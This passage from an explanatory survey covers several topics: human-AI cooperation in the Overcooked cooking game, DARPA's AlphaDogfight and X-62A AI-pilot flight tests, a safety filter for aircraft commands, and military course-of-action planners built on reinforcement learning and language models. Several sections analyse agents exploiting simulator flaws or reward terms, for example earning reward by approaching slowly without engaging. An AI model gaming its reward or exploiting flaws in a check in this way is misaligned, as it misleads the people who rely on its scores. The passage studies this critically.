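| Simulated human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
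| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with partners that had thirty-two different sets of habits wasn't enough without the less skilled partners, because an agent that has only trained with experts has never had to do a partner's share of the work.

In a study with 114 people, participants delivered more soups when teamed with FCP agents than with self-play agents or agents trained on imitators, and they preferred the FCP agents. The FCP agents also used both pots about equally, as people do. But the study may overstate FCP's advantage over agents trained on imitators, because Strouse and colleagues' imitators learned from only five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had collected.

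FCP still fails when no partner in the training pool behaves like the real one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to score. Every self-play partner makes onion soup, so an FCP agent spoils the tomato soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. Adding more self-play partners wouldn't help, because they would all make onion soup.

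*PopGen* (2026) tested agents with scripted partners that did only part of the job. With a partner that filled the pot and started it cooking but never served, an FCP agent served about 3.0 soups per game, a self-play agent served 5.6, and an agent trained with the paper's more varied partners served 8.1. When the partner filled the pot but didn't start it, the FCP and self-play agents served nothing, and the paper's agent served only 0.7. Training with a varied pool of partners, as FCP does, can therefore work worse than self-play for a particular partner, even if it works better on average.

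Other researchers have deliberately made the pool more varied. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) rewards training partners for behaving differently from one another. Its agents did better with people than FCP agents did, and matched the average score of human pairs. Matching human pairs is a modest standard in this game, since Carroll and colleagues' agent had already outscored them in some kitchens. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looks for partners whose habits clash, and its agent scored higher with people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which included a study with 40 people, human-agent teams still generally scored below teams of two agents.

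Most of these agents trained and played in the same kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained partners by self-play across randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with those partners in the same range of kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on its partner's actions.

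They compared it with five other methods, including FCP and the two methods that deliberately vary the partners, in games with 73 people in two kitchens. The new agent scored highest in both kitchens, although it had never trained in either and four of the other five methods had trained in each one. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The agents that had trained in a single kitchen failed when they played with AI partners in 100 other unfamiliar kitchens.

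More varied partners don't seem to explain this advantage. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool acted in the same situations. Their own pool scored 0.30, about the same as FCP's 0.31 and well below the 0.43 of the pool with clashing habits. The varied kitchens probably helped, because an agent can't memorise a route or a favourite pot when the layout keeps changing. The prediction task also helped, since agents trained without it did worse with unfamiliar AI partners. But varied layouts weren't enough by themselves. In a simpler game where two players had to meet at the same goal, an agent trained by self-play across many layouts scored about half as much as the new method when both the partner and the layout were unfamiliar.

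## From simulated dogfights to a real fighter aircraft

Unlike a Go program, which can be wrong only about its opponent, a program that learns to fly a fighter in a simulator can also be wrong about how the aircraft moves, what its sensors will detect and what counts as a hit. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to move such programs from simulators into real aircraft. In its forerunner, a simulated tournament called the AlphaDogfight Trials, an AI pilot beat an experienced human five times out of five.

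### A tournament in simulated F-16s

A dogfight is a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran a dogfighting contest for eight teams, including a university institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. APL built its simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an F-16 responds to its controls. The simulator ran much faster than real time, which suited reinforcement learning.

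APL also built practice opponents that the teams could train against. The simplest flew straight and level and ignored the other aircraft. Others followed scripts, such as slowing down sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy would overshoot. The strongest learned by playing against stored earlier versions of itself. APL's software chose skilled versions more often but kept some variety, to prevent the newest version from overfitting to a single opponent.

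The final event took place over three days in August 2020. Heron Systems, which was not one of the usual defence contractors, beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. Its agent then won 5 to 0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual reality headset.

DeMay and colleagues credit Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks. Heron's agent usually shot Banger down at what pilots call the merge, when two approaching fighters pass each other. In the last fight, Banger survived the early merges by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but he still lost.

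### What a head-on pass was worth

Lockheed Martin's team published the scoring rules. According to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the simulator didn't model bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

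$$D(d) = \frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

The rate rose from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, then dropped to 0 at closer range. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it flew below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within five minutes, the fight was a draw.

Under this formula, an attacker that flies straight at its opponent does most of its damage near the end of the pass. If the two aircraft close at a constant speed and the attacker keeps its nose on the target until it turns away $b$ feet from it, the attacker does a fraction $((3000-b)/2500)^2$ of the damage available in that pass. If each aircraft flies at 500 miles per hour, they cross the scoring zone in 1.7 seconds.

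| Distance at which the attacker turns away (feet) | Share of the available damage | Time left before the aircraft meet (seconds) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 16% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 0.7 |
| 800 | 77% | 0.5 |
| 500 | 100% | 0.3 |

To do all the damage it can, an attacker must keep flying at its opponent until a third of a second before they meet. With people on board, that would be extremely dangerous. The tournament rules that Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for colliding or coming too close. The researchers also don't mention the training rules that keep real aircraft apart in practice fights.

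The attack also depended on exact information. Pope and colleagues report that each agent received its opponent's position, speed and orientation without simulated sensor noise. At a distance of 1,000 feet, the scoring cone was only about 35 feet across, so an error of 20 feet in estimating the opponent's position could be enough to miss. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. APL designed Banger's display to give him the same information as the agent, but he had to read it from a screen, while the agent received it as numbers and could adjust its controls 50 times a second.

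Accurate aim is harder to classify. Some of it came from the perfect information, and some from the simplified gun, which hit whatever was in the cone. But a computer can probably hold an aircraft's nose on a target more steadily than a person can, and that advantage could carry over to a real fighter. An uncrewed aircraft might also be flown at a risk of collision that a pilot wouldn't accept. A head-on gun attack could therefore be useful in a real war even if the simulator exaggerated how well it worked.

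Within the contest, Heron's agent was no more overfit than Eurisko's fleet was in its wargame, because the simulator was where it had to win. Its attack would be overfit as advice to a fighter pilot if it failed once the opponent's position was uncertain or a collision counted against the attacker. APL could test this without an aircraft by adding sensor noise and a collision penalty to its simulator and running the same agents again.

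### The agent that turned away

Lockheed Martin's agent lost the final partly because its designers had trained it in a simulator that differed from the contest. The agent had two levels. At the lower level were three policies that could each fly a whole fight. One tried to get behind its opponent and stay there. The other two tried to point at the opponent from any direction, including head-on, and differed in how much they preferred close shots. Ten times a second, a fourth policy chose which of the three should fly. Its reward was

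$$r = -\frac{\theta}{180} + r_{\text{hit}} + r_{\text{hurt}} + r_{\text{floor}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent, $r_{\text{hit}}$ rewards the agent for having the opponent in its sights, $r_{\text{hurt}}$ penalises it for being in the opponent's, and $r_{\text{floor}}$ penalises it for flying too low. The first term is small and is meant to guide the agent before it has learned to score. Only the policy that chased from behind was penalised for getting too close, to keep it from overshooting.

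Fights often ended so soon after the first shot that the two shooting policies had little to learn from. The team gave both aircraft ten times their normal health while training these policies. This produced more shooting but made a single pass much less decisive than in the contest.

In the final, Lockheed Martin's agent usually stopped attacking within about 800 feet of its opponent and moved into a better position for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage on average. It was usually destroyed in the first head-on exchange, often when its opponent was almost destroyed too. Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health in training had taught it to value future position over immediate damage. The agent also had no information about its opponent's health, so it had no way to detect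 when attacking a moment longer would win the fight.

When the losing team's agent survived the first exchange, it generally went on to gain the better position. If that is right, Heron's advantage was concentrated in the part of the fight where the simulator was least realistic. This analysis comes from the losing team, but that team also had the most reason to study the fights closely.

The team had little warning from its own tests. It entered the version of the agent, out of 13, with the best record against three test opponents, with 191 wins and 57 losses in 300 fights. The test opponents were an early version of the agent and its two shooting policies, which the team considered similar to earlier versions of its rivals. None was much like the Heron agent in the final. Starting positions also varied more in the tests, so the test and final results aren't strictly comparable.

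Lockheed Martin's agent, like Heron's, beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5 to 0. It took shots head-on and from the side, and took advantage when the pilot gave up a good position. The result therefore wasn't unique to Heron's agent, although both agents had perfect information and no risk of collision.

Pope and colleagues found that their agent was sensitive to much smaller errors than any real sensor would make. On a different type of graphics processor, the same network's outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because of rounding. Over thousands of steps, these differences grew large enough to turn some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. Such sensitivity means that a real fight is unlikely to follow its simulated version closely, even with an excellent flight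 model. It doesn't imply a lower win rate, since tiny disturbances can help as often as they hurt.

### A real aircraft and a simulated enemy

In December 2022, four developers loaded their agents onto the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. A safety pilot was on board, ready to take over. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first, but skipped that stage to save a year or more.

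DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the team had no major problems but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". He considered the differences normal and did not describe them. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, flew its own agents on the X-62A that month in simulated fights beyond visual range.

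The flights tested the agents with real aerodynamics, but the enemy aircraft and the weapons existed only in software. If an agent had learned to exploit a flaw in how the simulated enemy flew, it could still have exploited that flaw while flying a real aircraft.

The X-62A may also have made the move out of the simulator easier than an ordinary fighter would. Engineers can program its controls to imitate other aircraft, and AFRL says it was imitating an F-16 in these tests. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, a Lockheed Martin engineer explains that agents send commands to the X-62A as they would to its simulated model. Engineers can therefore reduce the reality gap by making the aircraft behave more like the simulator. An agent that flies well on the X-62A may need further work before it can fly a standard F-16.

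The team made 21 flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, reprogramming the agents almost daily. The count of changed lines doesn't measure the gap between simulation and flight, because a programmer can fix a serious simulator error by changing one number or rewrite thousands of lines to add an unrelated feature.

### A real opponent

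In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds.

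The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and a member of the programme said in a DARPA video quoted by The War Zone that the agents broke none of the training rules. This is good evidence that a learned policy can fly close to another aircraft without endangering it, at least with the safeguards the team used, but it doesn't show who would win.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that the Pentagon didn't answer that question when asked. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he gave no numbers and didn't specify whether he meant simulated or real fights. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's AI pilot won 99.9% of its engagements. He didn't say against whom or under what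 conditions, so the figure can't be compared with a result in flight.

Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, has published the most specific account of the problems in flight. Its *Autonomy for the World* reports that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". In early flights, test pilots complained that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. The engineers added this rule to the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

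That sounds like Heron's tactic in 2020, but the company doesn't connect them, and the early flights may have involved an attack from behind. The company also doesn't explain why the agent closed in so fast. The simulator may have made fast approaches easier to control than they really are, which would be an error in the physics. Or its scoring may not have accounted for the danger, in which case better physics wouldn't have helped. The remedy worked either way because the pilots could see the bad behaviour and knew a good rule for avoiding it.

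Shield AI also lists conditions for stopping a practice fight, including flying below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The minimum altitude in the 2020 tournament was 1,000 feet. Under the tournament's damage formula, an attacker that turned away 1,000 feet from its target would give up 36% of the damage available in a head-on pass. An attacker that came no closer than 2,000 feet, the nearest approach that Kohler reports, would give up 84%. The aircraft in the real flights therefore stayed farther apart than the distances at which Heron's attack had done most of its damage. No public account describes anyone trying that attack in a real aircraft.

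The agents still had perfect information in the real flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that agents on the X-62A received their data from the adversary instead of finding it with sensors. The human pilot in September 2023 could therefore surprise the agent with a manoeuvre but could not disappear from its view. Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes that an adversary's state takes fewer than 100 numbers to describe, whereas sensors can produce megabits of data a second. Radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, warning receivers can report threats that aren't there, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against the sky. A real enemy would also try to cause such errors.

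### A filter for unsafe commands

DARPA and the Air Force gave the agents safety limits to prevent collisions and keep them from overstressing the aircraft. The public accounts don't explain these limits in detail, but a later paper, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of a different safety system for the same aircraft. That software takes commands from a pilot or an AI agent and changes them only when the aircraft approaches a limit.

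The software starts from a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that manoeuvre now, and calculates

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le\tau\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\tau,x)\big)\right\}$$

Here $x$ is the aircraft's current state and $\varphi_b(\tau,x)$ is its predicted state $\tau$ seconds into the backup manoeuvre. The function $h$ is at least 0 when the aircraft is within its limits, and $h_b$ is at least 0 when the aircraft has reached a condition it can safely maintain. If $h_I$ is at least 0, the aircraft can still escape within the next $T$ seconds by using the backup manoeuvre.

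Suppose the limit is a floor of 10,000 feet and the pilot dives. If the software predicts that the lowest point of a pull-out would be 13,000 feet, it leaves the pilot's commands almost unchanged. As the dive continues and the predicted lowest point falls towards 10,000 feet, the software gradually mixes in more of the pull-out until it has full control. The pilot feels a gentle correction instead of a sudden takeover.

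A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios in five flights and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The software kept the aircraft within those limits every time. These flights didn't include an AI agent, although the method doesn't depend on where the commands come from.

This kind of filter can protect an aircraft from a policy that has exploited a flaw in its simulator, even if nobody knows what the flaw was. It doesn't make the policy better at fighting, and the filter's predictions come from a model that may also be wrong. But that model only has to predict one familiar manoeuvre over a limited time, while a training simulator has to be right about every manoeuvre that a search might find. Engineers can also test the backup manoeuvre thoroughly in the air, which they can't do for all the behaviour that a policy might learn.

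In April 2026, the Test Pilot School tried out stricter safety rules for AI agents on the X-62A, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force announcement carried by EIN Presswire. The announcement doesn't specify whether these rules used the same method.

### Dodging simulated missiles

Lockheed Martin returned to the X-62A with an agent that evades missiles. The company's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that Lockheed trained the agent on billions of simulated missions and checked it in a detailed F-16 simulator. Students at the Test Pilot School then flew the agent through more than 100 test points, and the company says the results demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer".

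A test point is a planned set of conditions to try in flight, so 100 test points don't mean the agent escaped 100 times. The company hasn't published how often the agent escaped in simulation or in the air. It is also unclear, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), whether the team alternated between training and flight or flew an agent that it had finished training.

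According to the announcement, the team also tested software that monitors how closely the agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. The team could recreate flight events in the simulator, correct the agent and update the aircraft within hours. Swift's designers similarly used flight data to correct their racing drone's simulator, but unlike Lockheed Martin, they published the size of the errors.

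The missiles were almost certainly simulated, since people were on board and the company later described its earlier tests as using simulated target data. This limits what a successful transfer to the real aircraft can show. Suppose the program that guides the simulated missile updates its aim only ten times a second, and the agent learns to swerve just after each update. The swerve would work in the training simulator, and equally well in a real aircraft if the same program guided the missile there. The monitoring software would detect no problem, because the aircraft would be doing exactly what it did in simulation. Only a more accurate model of the missile, or measurements from real ones, could reveal the mistake.

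The flights can still show whether the aircraft turns as sharply as the simulator predicted and whether the agent copes with real delays in its controls. Errors in simulating turns or delays matter a great deal when the aircraft manoeuvres at its limits. They are also the easiest errors for engineers to measure, whereas the behaviour of an enemy's missile may be secret.

### Intercepting a live aircraft

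In the next series of flights, the target data came from a real sensor instead of a simulation. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which an agent used an infrared sensor in a pod under the X-62A to steer the aircraft towards a live T-38 jet. The agent completed 27 intercepts, each time bringing the X-62A into a tactical position relative to the T-38. The flights took place in April 2026 and became public in August, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

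The sensor tracks the other aircraft's heat. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* points out that such data are noisy, incomplete and often ambiguous, and that engineers usually simulate the sensors in flight tests so that they can study one problem at a time. Success in the earlier tests therefore didn't show that an agent could handle real sensor data.

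This is the clearest public evidence that an AI pilot can fly without the perfect information AI pilots had in 2020. The company calls the intercepts successful but doesn't say how many the agent attempted. If it made 27 independent attempts and all succeeded, its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 90%. If it made 50 attempts, only 54% succeeded. The announcement also gives no success rate in simulation for comparison.

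An intercept is easier than a dogfight in some ways, because the agent has to reach a useful position rather than keep an opponent inside a narrow cone while that opponent tries to escape and shoot back. The company doesn't say how hard the T-38 manoeuvred or whether its pilot tried to break the sensor's lock. An agent might follow a noisy track well enough to complete an intercept but not to hit anything with a gun.

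### Ordinary F-16s and uncertain models

The X-62A is one of a kind, but the Air Force wants to use AI pilots on many other aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying another F-16, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. It is one of the standard F-16s that the Air Force and DARPA have converted under the VENOM programme. These aircraft will show whether agents can fly without the X-62A's special controls.

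The flights at Eglin are part of Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the DARPA programme that follows ACE. Search describes AIR's plans as research on combat between several aircraft when the agents have only partial information, conditions change and outcomes are uncertain. All three were largely missing from the AlphaDogfight Trials, where two aircraft fought under fixed rules and each knew exactly where the other was.

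A planner can penalise tactics that rely on uncertain predictions, as some planners that use world models do. For a head-on gun attack, predictions should be very uncertain at short range, because the reported flights didn't get that close. The penalty would still miss a wrong assumption about an enemy's missile if every model shared it.

Search predicts that VENOM will use the aircraft's operational sensors to give the agents their information about a fight. That would allow a repeat of the 2020 contest with realistic information, a simulated gun and a safe distance between the aircraft. Heron's style of attack could do well under those conditions only if the agent could aim accurately from farther away and with less certain information about the target.

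## Software that generates military courses of action

The AI pilots flew one aircraft at a time, but other researchers are building software that plans for whole forces, which military staffs normally do by hand. A staff works out several courses of action for a mission, compares them and recommends one to the commander. US Army staffs follow the military decision-making process. Leaders of companies and smaller units use a shorter procedure and have little help.

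*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) lists four criteria for a course of action. It is suitable if it can accomplish the mission, feasible if the force has the time, space and resources to carry it out, and acceptable if the advantage justifies the cost and risk. It must also be distinguishable, or significantly different from the other candidates. Staffs also wargame their candidates by working through how the enemy might respond.

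Software can write candidate courses of action, score them in a combat simulator, or do both. If a staff writes three plans by hand, the simulator's errors can only affect the choice among those three. But when a program searches thousands of plans for the highest score, the optimizer's curse applies, and simulator errors probably account for some of the winning plan's score.

Rerunning the highest-scoring plan in the same simulator won't reveal what the simulator leaves out. If it leaves out mud, for example, tanks cross a wet field as fast as they drive on a road, and a plan that sends them across the field will score well every time.

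### Planners that learn by trial and error

*Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype planner built at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military. The researchers connected open-source learning software to AFSIM, a standard combat simulator of the US Department of Defense, and trained agents on highly simplified missions against air defences. In simulation, the agents learned to cooperate, for example by coordinating strike aircraft with jammers or decoys. But learning was inefficient and prone to collapse, and the researchers couldn't tell how much computing a realistic mission with dozens of aircraft would need.

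They used a simulator because there are few real missions to learn from, and nearly all of them succeeded. This also makes the simulator hard to check. If 98 of 100 real missions succeeded, a simulator that predicted success for every plan would be right 98% of the time but useless for choosing between plans. Commanders presumably cancelled or changed the plans they expected to fail, so the record contains little about bad plans.

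Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, tested how well learning copes with a larger battle. They used Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat simulator from the Naval Postgraduate School. Two sides of six or nine units each fight on a board of ten by ten hexagons, and score points by damaging enemy units and holding cities. The researchers compared three kinds of agent:

- The scripted agent follows hand-written rules.
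- The learning agent uses reinforcement learning to choose every unit's actions.
- The hybrid agent has learned managers, each of which sends a group of three units to one of 49 areas. Scripts then control how the units move and fight.

The managers and the learning agent trained for ten million steps against the scripted agent, on a repeating set of ten random scenarios. Black and Darken did this with five different sets, then ran 100,000 test games for each kind of agent on each set, always against the scripted agent.

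| Scenario set | Scripted agent | Learning agent | Hybrid agent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −20 | −572 | 692 |
| 2 | −64 | −366 | 671 |
| 3 | 162 | −334 | 580 |
| 4 | −117 | −693 | 13 |
| 5 | 263 | −1,051 | 493 |

The hybrid agent scored highest on every set, with an overall average of 490 against −603 for the learning agent. The paper gives the scripted agent's average as −0.9, although the five scores it lists average about 45; both figures are far below the hybrid agent's average.

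Learning alone had worked in earlier experiments on boards of up to five by five hexagons. The larger board has only four times as many hexagons, but if twelve units can each stand anywhere, it allows about 17 million times as many arrangements. A manager has much less to learn because it sees a simplified map and makes a new decision only when all its surviving units have reached their area. Computing was limited and scores were still rising when training stopped, so more training might have helped both methods.

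The test games used the same scenario seeds and opponent as the training, so they don't measure how the hybrid agent would do in an unfamiliar scenario or against an enemy that follows different rules. The 100,000 games make each average precise to within a few points, but the hybrid agent's scores ranged from 13 to 692 across the five sets, so its score on a sixth would be very uncertain. Running each trained manager on the other four sets would be an easy first check.

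A learned planner can also earn a high score without carrying out its mission. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an early prototype meant to give small-unit leaders a plan within six hours, using a computer that costs about $4,000 to $5,000. The software copies both sides' positions from the planning app that leaders already use into a simulator called RIDE. A reinforcement learning agent then controls a squad of about ten soldiers, who must destroy a similar-sized enemy squad in a copy of a US Army training village.

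Corbett trained five versions, changing one thing at a time:

| Version | Average reward | Enemy killed per run | Own losses per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills or losses | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five finished within four hours, but none met the standard for success. The version with the highest reward killed nobody. Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on routes that were better than nearby alternatives but not good enough.

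The reward values suggest another possible cause. The agent earns 0.002 points for each decision that takes it closer to the enemy and loses 0.0008 for each that takes it farther away. A run lasts up to 5,000 steps. If the agent makes one decision per step, it can earn up to 10 points just by approaching slowly, while destroying an enemy squad by killing its ten soldiers earns 9.5. Even stepping back and forth would earn 3 points over a full run. If this is what happened, a more realistic simulator wouldn't have fixed it, because the fault was in the rewards.

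Corbett proposes starting the learning from the leader's own plan and letting the software improve it, but hasn't tested this yet. Starting there could save time and might keep the search near behaviour a soldier considers sensible. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, similarly had to stay close to the behaviour of the recorded players.

AGAMOTTO can also play back a plan the leader has drawn. In a first trial, a simulated squad followed its planned route. Playback involves no search, so it doesn't select plans that benefit from the simulator's errors, but those errors still affect the result. For example, simulated soldiers can't take cover inside buildings or call for artillery, so a leader should trust the travel times more than the casualty figures.

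### Plans written by language models

Goecks and Waytowich, at the Army Research Laboratory, avoided the long training by using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The best earlier method for the scenario they tested had needed 112,000 simulated battles. Their system, COA-GPT, gives the model extracts from military doctrine, the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units on both sides. The model returns a plan within seconds, with one order for each friendly unit. An officer can then ask for changes in plain English.

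Since the model writes its plan without trying thousands of alternatives in the simulator, it has little chance to find the simulator's errors. Goecks and Waytowich used the simulator only to score the finished plans. The simulator was a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units.

The simulated enemy's ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and fired at whatever came within range, while its one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. A plan that works against this enemy could fail against one that moves its reserves to meet an attack. The researchers acknowledge that the enemy is simplistic and want future simulations to represent enemy commanders' intentions.

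Each version of the system generated five plans, and each plan was run ten times in the game. The game is mostly deterministic, so runs of the same plan tend to turn out alike, and the effective sample size is closer to five than to 50. Even without human feedback, the text-only version averaged a higher score than every earlier AI method. After feedback, the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert.

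The feedback was always the same two instructions, which assigned units to deal with particular parts of the enemy force. Anyone who knew how the game controlled that force could give good advice about it. The improvement therefore shows that the software followed instructions, but some of the improvement may come from advice that suited this one scenario.

The score also doesn't show how the plans differ in losses. A side gains 10 points for each enemy unit it destroys and for each of its own units that advances over a bridge, and loses 10 for each unit lost or pulled back over a bridge. A plan that destroys four enemy units and loses two scores the same as one that destroys eight and loses six, if their bridge crossings are equal. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the earlier AI methods did, while the human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. The researchers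 suggest that this is because COA-GPT's plans gave each unit only one order, at the start, while the expert gave orders throughout the battle.

A commander might find such losses unacceptable, and acceptability is one of the four criteria. COA-GPT instructs its language model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, so the model that wrote a plan is also the first to evaluate it.

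In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to provide a more demanding opponent. In their system, one language-model agent proposes routes, another estimates the likely success and losses on each, and a third turns them into a timed plan. A rule-based check then sends back any plan that breaks a limit, such as the available ammunition. The finished plan runs in ACTS, a two-dimensional simulator of aircraft attacking ground defences. The opponent is another language model, trained on battles in ACTS, that predicts where the aircraft will go.

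Dividing the planning between agents raised the success rate from 72% for a single language model to 86% in tests against a simpler opponent that makes no predictions. The full planner succeeded in 61% of runs against the predictive opponent. The two tests may have used different mixtures of scenarios, so the change of opponent may not account for the whole difference.

They also tested seven plans against three opponents. One opponent made no predictions, another made predictions, and the third made predictions and had received extra training to concentrate on the most important aircraft.

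| Plan | Success with no prediction | Success with ordinary prediction | Success with focused prediction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62% | 90% | 53% |
| 2 | 66% | 80% | 53% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 66% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 70% | 67% |
| 6 | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 78% | 80% | 73% |

A different plan ranks first against each opponent. Plan 3 ranks first against the opponent that makes no predictions and last against the one with ordinary prediction. If a staff tested its plans against only one opponent, the ranking would reflect the choice of opponent as much as the quality of the plans.

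Some of these differences may be due to chance. The paper's appendix gives 100 repetitions as the standard, but several of the percentages, such as 53.3 and 73.3, can't come from 100 runs and would be consistent with 15. With only 15 runs, a gap of 20 percentage points can easily arise by chance.

A more sophisticated opponent isn't always harder to beat. On average, the seven plans did about as well against the opponent that made ordinary predictions as against the one that made none. The researchers suggest that decoys misled the predicting opponent. In another test, plans written by the language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded on easy scenarios 7% of the time against the opponent that made no predictions and 4% of the time against the focused one. When the general-purpose language model GLM-5 played the opponent, the success rate was 67%.

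In the paper's main results, the focused opponent stops an average of 71.5% of plans across the eight combinations of planner and difficulty, compared with 66% for the opponent that makes no predictions. These results don't show the 31.8% increase over a traditional rule-based opponent that the paper also claims.

Although Huang and colleagues call their verification "high-fidelity", they never tested a plan outside ACTS. The opponent learned from ACTS, and the researchers measured the accuracy of its predictions against ACTS too. A better opponent can reveal that a plan relies on a passive enemy, but not that it relies on a false rule. For example, ACTS calculates the chance that a shot will hit as

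$$p = p_{\text{base}}\left(\alpha + \beta\left(1-\frac{d}{R}\right)\right) \quad \text{for } d \le R$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the weapon's basic chance of hitting, $d$ is the distance to the target, $R$ is the weapon's maximum range, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. Beyond $R$ the chance is zero. If $p_{\text{base}}$ is 50% and $\alpha$ is 0.6, an aircraft exactly at the maximum range has a 30% chance of being hit, and one a metre farther away has none. A search could find routes that run just outside the maximum range. Even the strongest opponent in ACTS couldn't hit an aircraft on such a route, but a real crew wouldn't know an enemy's range to the metre.

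### Speed, choice and viability

The first argument for planning software is speed, since a plan that takes too long may arrive after the opportunity has passed. RAND also lists the ability to handle more data of different kinds, better coordination and more efficient use of people. Another RAND report, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, adds that reinforcement learning could give human planners solutions they wouldn't have thought of. Software can also be more consistent, because a program that checks ammunition will check it in every plan, while a tired officer may forget.

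In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH. Such comparisons can produce headlines that seem to conflict, because speed, the number of options and the share judged viable are different measures. In an invented example, a staff produces three options in 20 minutes, all of them viable, while a program produces 30 in ten seconds, of which 18 are viable. Accurate headlines could state either that the program was 120 times as fast and found six times as many viable options, or that 40% of its options were unusable while none of the staff's were.

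Checking the options also takes time. At two minutes each, checking all 30 would take an officer an hour, three times as long as the staff took to plan by hand. But an officer who needs only one viable option would find it after three or four minutes on average. Results can also differ because one report gives the average for several programs and another gives the result for the best one.

"Viable" needs a definition too. A judge who checks that the aircraft exist and have enough fuel is testing whether the plan is feasible, not whether it would succeed against an enemy who fights back. Even experienced judges can disagree with a simulator about which plans would succeed. Huang and colleagues had human experts and the simulator ACTS rank the same seven plans. The rankings were identical except that the experts put Plan 1 first and Plan 6 second, while ACTS reversed them. The researchers treat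 the simulator's ranking as correct, but nobody can tell which ranking was right without an outside test.

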